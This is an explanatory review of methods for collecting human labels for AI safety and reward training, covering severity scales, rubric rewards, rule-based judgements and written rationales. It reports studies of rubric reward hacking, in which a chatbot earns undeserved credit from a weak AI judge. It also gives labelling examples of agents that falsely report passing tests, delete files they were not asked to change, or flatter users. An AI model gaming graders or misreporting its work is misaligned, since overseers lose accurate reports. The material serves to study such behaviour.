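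P(U = 1 | S = s₁) ≥ P(U = 1 | S = s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂

P(S ≥ s | U = 1) ≥ P(S ≥ s | U = 0)

Nobody can observe severity directly, so U has to come from other people's judgements. Mishra and colleagues take these judgements either from trained reviewers, who follow written guidelines and answer "safe" or "unsafe", or from the rest of the crowd.

For the first property, their metric is the monotonic precision area (MPA). The precision of a score is the share of items with exactly that score that are violations. The metric adds up how much the precision rises from lower scores to higher ones, subtracts any falls, and divides by the largest possible total, M:

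MPA = (1/M) × Σ_s Σ_{i<s} [precision(s) − max_{j≤i} precision(j)]

M is 2 for a three-point scale and 6 for a five-point scale. Points that a labeller never uses add nothing, and a negative result counts as zero.

The metric for the second property is the weighted recall area (WRA):

WRA = Σ_s P(S < s | U = 0) × P(S = s | U = 1)

This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation. A tie counts as a failure.

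Suppose three labellers each score 20 replies from 0 (harmless) to 2 (very harmful), and trained reviewers have decided that 10 of the replies are violations.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among replies scored 0 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Violations among replies scored 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 | never used |
| Violations among replies scored 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
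| MPA | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| WRA | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Ana's precision rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.0. Her score of 1 contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and her score of 2 contributes (1.0 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.3. The total is 1.6, and dividing by 2 gives an MPA of 0.80. Of the 10 harmless replies, she gave 8 a score of 0 and the other 2 a score of 1, so her WRA is 0.8 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.76.

Ben separates violations from harmless replies almost as well as Ana does, but the replies he rates 2 are no more likely to be violations than those he rates 1. A team could merge those two points without losing information. Cleo makes no mistakes, yet she has the lowest MPA because she never uses the middle of the scale. A low MPA can therefore come from a habit of choosing the ends of the scale rather than from poor judgement.

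More familiar statistics can miss Ben's problem. Mishra and colleagues simulated labellers who gave 0 to most items and chose at random among the higher points for the severe ones. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, hardly changed, but MPA fell sharply.

### Which groups respond to severity, and to whose idea of it

Mishra and colleagues first applied the metrics to a dataset of AI-generated images that people of different ethnicities, ages and genders had scored from 0 to 4. They used the most common score within each group. Measured against the trained reviewers, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. These groups separated safe images from unsafe ones as well as the others did, but a higher score from them was a weaker sign of a violation. For East Asian raters overall, the share of violations did not rise consistently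 between scores of 1 and 3.

Black groups had the lowest values on both metrics when compared with the rest of the crowd, but did not stand out when compared with the trained reviewers. The researchers suggest that the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. A low value may therefore reflect a fault in the standard used for comparison rather than in the raters.

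They also analysed a dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower MPA. People aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results, perhaps because the comments came from websites where that age group is most active, so they understood the slang.

The reference can also reflect how obvious a violation is rather than how severe it is. Five trained reviewers judged each image, and an image that all five call unsafe counts for more than one they disagree on. But reviewers may all notice a mild violation and disagree about a severe one that is hard to spot. How often people choose an item in comparisons has the same limitation.

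If MPA is low, the researchers advise looking for unused points and plotting the share of violations at each score. A low WRA may mean that too many answers are in the middle of the scale. They warn against using the metrics to exclude groups, but suggest choosing the most responsive raters from each group. This could remove some of the diversity the team wanted, because the most responsive raters are those who agree most closely with the reference.

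### When averaging throws the detail away

Kagrecha and colleagues found that extra points on the scale can be very useful when a team has several ratings for each reply and wants to know what a larger population would think. This is true only if the team does more than average the ratings.

The researchers had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then used the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict how the other 19 people's answers were distributed. One method, simple averaging, took the share of people who gave each answer and adjusted it slightly towards the usual pattern. The other was a small neural network that took each person's answer as input and could learn their habits.

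With binary answers, the network needed about 17 people to match an average across 18 people. With a five-point scale it needed about 10, or 44% fewer, and with an eleven-point scale it needed 54% fewer.

The reason is that averaging reduces every answer to a yes or no. To estimate the share of the population that would answer y or lower, it calculates

(number of people who answered y or lower) / (number of people)

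Calculating the share of people who would rate a reply 3 or lower treats a 4 the same as a 5, and a 1 the same as a 3. But if a labeller who nearly always gives 1 or 2 gives a 4, other people will probably rate the reply even higher, and the network can learn this from earlier answers. It can learn much less from a yes/no question, because the answer doesn't show how close the person was to giving the other one.

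Kagrecha and colleagues argue that typical chatbot training similarly wastes information when developers reduce the strength of a preference to a win, loss or tie. Even when the network predicted only the share of people on each side of zero, it needed 29% fewer people with a five-point scale and 36% fewer with an eleven-point scale.

The network needs extra ratings to learn from. In the researchers' example, a team wants opinions on 10,000 items and would normally collect 20 ratings for each, or 200,000 in total. With the network, it collects 14 for each item, plus 20 for each of 1,000 training items. The total is 160,000 ratings, 20% fewer.

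Few teams work under these conditions, however. In the experiment, the same people answered every question, whereas labellers usually divide the items between them, and many training sets have only one label per item. A single label can't be combined with others, and a new labeller has no past answers that would reveal their habits. The study also asked people about their attitudes instead of having them judge chatbot replies. As in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the researchers created the shorter scales by merging answers given on a longer one, and here they turned neutral answers into a random yes or no.

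Kagrecha and colleagues don't expect the benefit to keep growing as scales get longer. On a 100-point scale, people might answer only in fives or tens. Such answers are also inconsistent, which is another reason to be wary of 0 to 100 scales for harm.

### Deciding what to block

Many harm labels go to a system that either blocks or allows a reply. A team can collect severity ratings and choose the cut-off later, or ask labellers directly whether the policy requires blocking the reply. Teams have tried both approaches. Some collapsed a four-point harm scale to two levels after using it, and others abandoned a 1 to 5 scale after a pilot.

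Severity ratings are more flexible. A developer could use the same labels to block anything rated 3 or above in a homework helper for children, but only 4 or above in a tool for pharmacists. The ratings also let the developer treat a missed 5 as a worse error than a missed 3.

But a five-point scale offers only four places to put the cut-off, and two of them are next to the midpoint. Suppose labellers rate 1,000 replies and give 500 of them a 1, 200 a 2, 180 a 3, 80 a 4 and 40 a 5. Blocking replies rated 3 or higher removes 300, while blocking those rated 4 or higher removes 120. The difference is the 180 replies rated 3, the rating that labellers are most likely to have used to mean different things. An even number of points would remove the midpoint, but would make undecided labellers choose a side.

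The direct question lets labellers concentrate on the decision itself. They don't have to think about whether an obviously dangerous reply deserves a 4 or a 5, because the system would block it either way. The question is a good choice when the policy is settled and the labellers know it well, but if the policy changes, the team may have to label everything again.

A classifier trained on yes/no answers outputs a probability, so developers can still adjust its cut-off. But this probability estimates how likely a labeller is to say "yes". If a developer lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, the system also blocks replies that most labellers would allow, and the harms in these replies aren't necessarily milder.

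A team that expects its policy to change can combine the two questions. Labellers rate severity for the whole dataset, and trained reviewers answer the direct question for a few hundred of the same replies. The team then calculates the share of replies at each score that reviewers would block, which is the precision that Mishra and colleagues use. If the shares for scores 1 to 5 are 1%, 5%, 45%, 92% and 100%, the team can allow replies rated 1 or 2, block those rated 4 or 5, and send the 3s to a reviewer. When the policy changes, reviewers only need to judge the sample again.

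The team should also calculate these shares separately for each labeller. If reviewers would block 20% of one labeller's 3s and 70% of another's, the team can't apply the policy consistently with a single cut-off, and the direct question is safer.

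## Do several narrow yes/no questions work better than one broad judgement?

A labeller who rates how harmful a reply is has to notice each fault, decide how serious it is and combine everything into one number. A developer can instead ask about each fault separately and combine the answers with a formula. "How harmful is this reply?" then becomes several questions such as "Does the reply give a dose without asking about other medicines?" AI developers call a list of such criteria a rubric, and many now use rubrics to compute rewards in reinforcement learning when no program can check the answer.

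### Three questions about paracetamol

Suppose the developer asks three questions about replies to the man with the sore back:

- **Limit:** Does the reply give a dose without stating the daily maximum?
- **Other medicines:** Does the reply give a dose without asking about other medicines? (Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.)
- **Doctor:** Does the reply leave out when to see a doctor?

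*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for turning yes/no answers into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive if a "yes" means the reply has a desirable feature and negative if it means the reply has a fault. Ignoring the signs, the formula adds up the weights of the desirable features the reply has and the faults it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights. The result lies between 0 and 1.

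| Reply | Faults | Equal weights | Weights of 6, 3 and 1 | Same weights, veto on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tablets every four hours until the pain goes | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same dose, asks about other medicines, explains when to see a doctor | Limit | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Same dose, "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" | Other medicines, doctor | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuses to discuss medicines, explains when to see a doctor | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

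With equal weights, the second reply scores higher than the third, although it still lets the man take twelve tablets a day. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also adds up five yes/no criteria, so a reply to a suicidal person can score 4 out of 5 without checking whether that person is in danger.

Unequal weights fix the order here, but somebody has to choose them, and weights of 4, 3 and 3 would put the second reply back in front. Overlapping criteria also distort the total. If the developer adds a question about whether the reply mentions a pharmacist, replies that send people elsewhere for help may earn points twice for nearly the same thing.

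A veto prevents minor merits from making up for a dangerous fault. But it gives the first two replies the same score of zero, so training doesn't favor the one that at least asks about other medicines. One mistaken answer can also make a good reply fail, as it could in the DICES dataset, where a single "yes" was enough to label a conversation unsafe.

The refusal gets full marks under every formula because the questions are only about faults. So the developer also needs to ask whether the reply helps the man, or combine the rubric with ordinary comparisons.

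Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a different way of combining answers from exam design in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They assume that each reply has a hidden quality, θ, and that each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. The standard model of this kind is

P(criterion met) = σ(a × (θ − b))

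The reward then depends on what the pattern of answers reveals about θ. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of rubrics than one trained with a standard algorithm, and gained more on the hardest criteria. But the method assumes that all the criteria reflect one quality. A criterion gets a high discrimination if replies that meet it also tend to meet the others, whether or not it is important. If polished replies omit the dose limit as often as clumsy ones do, including it will have little effect on the reward.

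### Harm flags and named rules

OpenAI moved from a broad question to narrow ones while developing InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labellers originally judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. Labellers instead gave an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes/no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

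OpenAI used these flags to compare models, but trained the reward model on rankings of four to nine replies. Many of the flagged problems were too rare for OpenAI to find significant differences between models. Some of the flags were also broad. "Gives harmful advice" requires much the same speculation as the question it replaced, and a single flag covered violence, abuse, terrorism and self-harm.

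Later in 2022, DeepMind used narrow questions in training. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers reduced the answers to "break" or "follow" and discarded "unsure". They trained one reward model to predict these judgements from the conversation and the text of the rule, and trained others on people's choices of the best reply. They used both kinds to train Sparrow.

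The researchers also tested whether specific rules were better than a general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an earlier chatbot break either a specific rule or the general one. Raters judged every conversation against all the rules, with two people for each rule. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

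This is good evidence for narrow questions, because the conversations were the same. But people gave many answers about each conversation under the specific rules and only one under the general rule, so some of the improvement may come from extra attention. Agreement was also low for subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

Specific rules helped the trained classifier too. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that took each rule as input ranked them correctly 85% of the time. A general classifier, trained only on whether the chatbot had broken any rule, was correct 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The two classifiers also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

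But a specific rule can be the wrong one. One of Sparrow's rules barred it from giving medical advice and required it to suggest a doctor instead. Both the dangerous paracetamol reply and the one that gives the correct daily maximum break this rule, so the model would learn nothing about which one is dangerous.

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so, but training did not reduce violations of the rule on medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow often found convincing medical information online. Many of the people choosing the best reply had also never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them.

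Specific rules also miss harms that nobody listed. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. A team can keep one broad question to catch such cases and write new rules from them. The narrow questions are still necessary, because people rarely steered a conversation towards financial advice unless they were assigned that rule, even though the general rule's instructions mentioned it.

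Sparrow's developers estimated the probability that a reply followed each rule, and combined these scores in two ways. In training they used the ordinary average, but to choose between candidate replies they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. If a reply scores 0.95 on 22 rules and 0.01 on one other, its average is 0.91 and its geometric mean is 0.78. A reply that scores 0.95 on every rule gets 0.95 by either method. The geometric mean penalises one flagrant violation more heavily, but a reply can still partly make up for it by following the other rules.

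### Sixteen behaviours in 400 conversations

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) compared narrow questions with ratings and comparisons. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, each about 30 turns long. In the researchers' method, ABC-Eval, paid labellers answered yes/no questions about every chatbot turn, covering 16 behaviours such as ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. In other tasks, labellers rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, either for each turn or for the whole conversation, or chose the better of two conversations on each quality. A second person labelled 100 of the conversations.

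Agreement was higher for most of the behaviours than for most of the ratings and comparisons. The behaviour labels also better explained how highly the students had rated their own conversations, so the agreement was not limited to trivial details. But before each behaviour task, ABC-Eval labellers practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and had to do well on the third conversation. This training may account for some of the higher agreement.

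The number of questions labellers handled at once also seems to have mattered. In the first pilot, each task covered four to nine behaviours, which labellers found hard to keep track of, and alpha was only 0.18. The researchers then split the work into tasks with one to four related behaviours, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second pilot had a larger share of graduate-level labellers, but alpha also rose within that group, from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots used only a few conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

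*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) gives agreement figures for nine of the behaviours, based on 1,634 chatbot replies that two people had labelled. The table shows five of these behaviours, with kappas calculated from the published figures.

| Behaviour | Replies flagged | Raw agreement | Flags that the other labeller matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
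| Gets a fact wrong | 7% | 95% | 68% | 0.65 |
| Ignores the user | 10% | 92% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Shows empathy | 38% | 77% | 70% | 0.51 |
| Contradicts common sense | 20% | 82% | 56% | 0.44 |
| Contradicts itself | 6% | 93% | 44% | 0.41 |

When one labeller flagged a chatbot for contradicting itself, the other usually didn't, although raw agreement makes self-contradiction look like one of the easier behaviours to label. To spot a contradiction, labellers have to remember what the chatbot wrote many turns earlier and decide whether the two statements really conflict. They agreed more about empathy, even though it sounds much more subjective.

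Narrow questions also take time. Labelling the behaviours that the researchers kept in their final version took a median of 15 minutes per conversation. Rating every turn took 20 minutes, but rating the whole conversation once took less than three. Finch, Finch and Choi recommend rating the whole conversation once to measure overall quality, and labelling behaviours to find out what a chatbot does wrong.

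### Turning comments into yes/no principles

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted narrow judgements from written feedback instead of asking labellers yes/no questions. The feedback came from a public dataset in which up to three people had written a paragraph about each response. A language model converted each comment into principles, each with a verdict, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the passage that supported each verdict.

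The Nvidia researchers give three reasons for this format. People like responses for different reasons, such as humour on one website and correctness on another, so a label is clearer if it names the reason. Judging one response at a time avoids the bias towards whichever response comes first. And people disagree about the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4, especially for a single quality, where they would have to distinguish "concise" from "very concise". The researchers therefore removed the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly fulfilled, which also removed information about borderline cases.

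The researchers kept a principle only if all three people's comments contained a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked whether the principle and verdict matched the comment in 126 examples. Their majority judgement agreed with the language model's in 88.9% of cases, and the kappa between the volunteers was 0.447. They did not check whether the comment was right about the response.

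The researchers then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of similar data. Both benchmarks below test whether a reward model can identify the better response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
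| Trained on many principles, tested with one suited to each type of task | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Same model, always tested on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained only on whether the response was helpful | 79.9 | 71.4 |

The model trained on principles did best, but the researchers had specified which principle mattered for each type of task. When they instead asked about accuracy on every task, its lead over the comparison model on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. This format lets developers choose the question, which is an advantage only if they know which one to ask.

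The researchers also used the principles to train the chatbot Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the principles and to 47.5 with comparisons. This test of the two methods is less fair, because the reward model for the principles reasoned step by step before answering and the one for comparisons did not.

### Each criterion still needs judgement

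People can disagree even about whether a plain event happened. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), people judged only whether a story's continuation included an injury. The researchers still audited some of the labels, had two people label every test item, and sent disagreements to a more trusted auditor.

Medical criteria are harder. OpenAI's HealthBench tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Physicians also graded some responses to check the model's work.

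*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements on 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of a little under 0.4. The dataset has no overall ratings, so it can't show whether the same physicians would have agreed more or less on those.

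Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or was noise. Removing harsh graders or rewriting a few bad criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on those that checked a fact or a procedure.

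Missing information had a clearer effect. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but they did not rise when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Physicians might disagree about the paracetamol reply because they don't know whether the man has liver disease, and a team could fix that by stating it in the case. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

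Physicians also disagree about how explicit a reply must be. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same responses to Chinese medical cases. Their least consistent grades were often for plausible responses that only implied medication limits or emergency thresholds. If a reply tells the man to "be careful not to take too many", one physician might decide that it states a limit and another that it doesn't.

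A criterion may also not apply to a response. For example, a reply that gives no dose neither meets nor fails "states the daily maximum for the dose". For *RAR^2* (2026), two experts could mark a criterion as "pass", "fail" or "drop", and a dropped criterion would not affect the reward for that response. They judged about 13% to 15% of the items inapplicable. If the only options had been "met" and "not met", those items would have added or removed points even though they did not apply.

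### Learning the letter of a criterion

A chatbot trained on a rubric learns to do whatever earns credit, and in most current training an AI judge awards that credit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small chatbot on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check whether the chatbot had really met the criteria that its judge had newly marked as met.

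With the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The chatbot trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench later in training, even as its reward kept rising.

The undeserved credits were of three kinds:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the judge accepted only some of them.
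- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the reply had left unstated.
- In 29%, the reply covered the right topic but did not make the required claim.

A team can reduce the first problem by splitting criteria. If one criterion requires a reply to state the daily maximum and ask about other medicines, a reply that does only one of these may get full credit. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts wrote the rubrics using a handbook that required each criterion to be a single assertion that a judge could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing.

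Better judging didn't help with faults that the rubric left out. Even when the chatbot was trained with the stronger judge, leading models that used the rubric preferred the trained version, while those that judged without it preferred the original. The trained chatbot's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No criterion in these rubrics had a negative weight, so a longer reply could earn more points, and a new mistake lowered the score only if a criterion covered it. Developers can add criteria for false or irrelevant statements, but they also need an occasional overall judgement to find which criteria are missing.

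Rubrics don't always make replies longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated yes/no criteria each. The share of points it earned on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its replies became a third shorter. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, and some factual ones remained unmet. Developers can see which criteria the chatbot still fails from the separate answers, but not from the total score.

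### Labelling what an agent did

An AI agent's record may contain hundreds of actions, so "Did the assistant behave well?" leaves a great deal to the labeller. Questions about deception or flattery also invite guesses about motives. Narrow questions can refer to visible events instead:

- **Deception:** Did the final message report that a test had passed when the log shows that it failed?
- **Overstepping permission:** Did the agent delete a file that the user had not asked it to change?
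- **Flattery:** Did the agent abandon a correct answer after the user objected without giving a reason?

One of Sparrow's rules was a simple version of the question about deception. It barred the chatbot from claiming to take real-world actions, such as sending an email, because it could only converse. A labeller who knows that the chatbot can't send email doesn't have to decide whether it meant to deceive anyone. Labellers recorded a violation in 27% of 1,435 ratings for this rule, though many of the ratings came from conversations in which people were trying to provoke one.

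*RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics to reward safe behaviour in agents that take actions. Using 200 training cases, the researchers compared rubrics written by three AI models with a version that people had revised. The revised version was generally stricter, and the researchers suggest that people had mostly corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores under the revised version by an average of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, scores differed between its versions by a similar amount, 0.120.

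These figures measure agreement between rubrics, not whether two people would agree that an agent had overstepped its permission. The low agreement on self-contradiction in ABC-Eval is a reason for caution, because labellers reading an agent's record may have to connect events that are much further apart. Showing them the user's instruction and the relevant action side by side would probably help, but whoever selects the action would then be doing part of the judging.

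An agent can also deceive without making a false statement. For example, it might accurately report every successful test but never mention that it skipped the difficult ones. A labeller could catch this if asked "Did the agent leave out anything the user would want to know?", but that is another broad question.

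## What does a written explanation add to a label?

Having to write an explanation such as "No daily limit. He could take twelve" may make the labeller read more carefully. Someone else can use the explanation to check the label, and a model can learn from it. If the developer never reads the explanations, the only possible benefit is more careful reading by the labeller.

### Making the labeller read more carefully

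The best evidence for this benefit comes from web search. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to people's searches. They collected 3,500 judgements under each of three designs. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had first reported the experiment in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016).

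In the simplest design, workers chose one of four options, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their choice. Because this reason was an excerpt rather than free text, a program could check whether it was on the page. The last design added reviewers. The researchers then reduced the answers to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with an official set of judgements.

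| Design | Accuracy with the fewest workers | Accuracy with five workers | Kappa between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating and copied excerpt | 80% (one worker) | 92% | 0.79 |
| Rating and copied excerpt, then review | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% | 0.85 |

For the second row, the researchers ignored what the excerpts said, so the improvement came only from requiring workers to provide them. One worker who copied an excerpt was nearly as accurate as a majority vote of five workers who didn't. The researchers suggest that finding a passage to support a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, so guessing no longer saves time.

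Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task when they had to copy an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. But these workers made up only 8% of the total, though they did about half the work. They also took longer to reach full speed when they had to copy text. In a 2007 study that Kutlu and colleagues cite, highlighting the phrases that supported a label doubled the time the task took.

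The researchers paid five cents per task in both designs, so people who wanted quick money may have avoided the copying task and left it to more careful workers. This is still a benefit for a team that hires online workers, but a team with a fixed group of employees might see a smaller one.

Free-text reasons have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling experiment in which asking for justifications alone did not improve accuracy. In another experiment, workers justified their answers, then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more. Compulsory comments have also produced a lot of unhelpful text that is hard to filter out automatically.

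However, an excerpt can't show that something is missing. Workers who judged a page irrelevant often had nothing suitable to copy, and some entered "N/A". Similarly, a labeller could copy "every four hours until the pain goes" from the paracetamol reply, but a reader wouldn't know whether the objection was to the frequency or to the missing limit. Teams that want to catch omissions therefore need at least an optional box for free text.

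### Letting someone else check the label

In the design with reviewers, a second worker, the reviewer, saw the search, the web page, and the first worker's rating and excerpt. The reviewer either agreed or gave a new rating, and explained the decision in free text. In one case, the first worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the worker's excerpt was about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer spotted the contradiction and corrected the rating. Without the excerpt, the reviewer would have had to redo the whole task to find the mistake.

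The first workers were wrong about 22% of the pages. Reviewers corrected most of these errors, leaving 4% of the pages wrong, and introduced no new ones. The article attributes this result to "the second-stage reviewer", but the 4% error rate matches the 96% accuracy of four reviewers voting together. With one reviewer, accuracy was only 85%. The kappa of 0.85 may also overstate how much the reviewers agreed independently, because they all saw the same first rating and could have partly followed it.

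A program can do some of the checking. Kutlu and colleagues kept only the ratings whose excerpts resembled another worker's excerpt from the same page, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in a follow-up study.

Written explanations can also reveal a problem with the question. One reviewer lowered the rating of an Australian dog rescue site because the person searching was probably American, but the search didn't mention a country.

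### Describing what the user wants

Whether labellers judge a prompt harmful depends largely on what they think the user is trying to do. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked six university students to describe the user's goal in one sentence and rate each prompt "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". Their dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to judge. One prompt asks a sharpshooter called Raven, who lives in a dystopian future, how to hit targets in the video game PUBG. The labeller wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a video game, and rated the prompt completely safe.

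The sentences had a median length of 11 words, and the students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt. After the researchers reduced the ratings to "safe" and "harmful", agreement (kappa) was 0.55 on the prompts that several students had labelled. No students labelled the prompts without also describing the goal, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions improved agreement.

The students' labels differed from those in the source dataset for 27.5% of the prompts. The students labeled 15.2% of all prompts harmful when the source had labeled them safe, and 12.3% safe when the source had labeled them harmful. These differences don't measure test-retest consistency, because the original labels didn't come from the students.

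The descriptions also help distinguish a misunderstanding from a strict opinion. A student rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "completely harmful" and described the goal as getting ways to insult someone. The student had understood the request, so anyone who finds the label too strict disagrees with the student about the policy.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned to output only the label, and the other to write the user's goal and then the label. They scored both versions using F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts the model catches with the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct.

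| | Label only | Goal, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| After training | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Writing down the goal helped even before training, and training on the students' descriptions widened the gap. In a separate test with a larger model, replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the descriptions raised it to 0.822.

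The researchers also used the descriptions as a reward in reinforcement learning. A wrong label got no reward, and the reward for a correct label also depended on whether another language model judged that the stated goal matched the student's. Average F1 on five tests was 0.836, compared with 0.818 when the reward depended only on the label and the output format. The confidence intervals overlap, and the score was lower on two of the tests. The model that compared the goals agreed with a human expert in only 74% of the cases checked, so the reward was fairly noisy.

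### Rewarding a grader for finding the same faults

Some reward models are language models that write a critique of two replies and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward these models only for choosing correctly. With two options, a model can often write a poor critique and still choose correctly by luck, and training then reinforces that critique.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared AI graders' critiques with people's critiques of the same replies. When the AI grader chose correctly, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers call the mismatched critiques flawed, although some may have given a different but valid reason.

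Their method, RM-NLHF, turns the human critique into a reward in these steps:

1. The grader writes a critique and chooses a reply.
2. If the choice is wrong, the reward is 0. (If the output has the wrong format, it is −1.)
3. If the choice is right, GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from both critiques, leaves out minor complaints, and looks for matches.
4. It calculates P, the share of the grader's arguments that the person also made, and R, the share of the person's arguments that the grader also made. The similarity score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
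5. The reward is 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The researchers set λ, the size of the bonus, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a person wrote that the worse of two replies about paracetamol leaves out the daily limit and ignores other medicines. A grader chooses correctly but objects to the missing limit, the short length and the blunt tone. Only the missing limit matches the person's reasons, so the grader's precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4, and it gets no bonus. A grader that mentions the limit, the other medicines and the tone has an F1 of 0.8 and gets the bonus.

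A human critique makes it much easier to judge whether a grader's critique is correct. The researchers labelled 49 grader critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini matched these labels 86% of the time when it compared the grader's main arguments with the human critique, but only 49% of the time when it judged the grader's critique directly.

Most datasets don't include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for pairs without one. They kept updating this model during training because the grader's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a human critique, and ordinary rewards to the rest, worked worse than giving no bonus.

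A 7-billion-parameter grader trained this way averaged 0.634 on seven tests, compared with 0.616 for one that learned only from correct choices. (The paper reports the first average as 0.648, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The researchers also trained a chatbot with each grader. On average, AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the first grader, RM-NLHF, in 52% of cases and the other chatbot in 39%.

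### Using critiques on a fifth of the data

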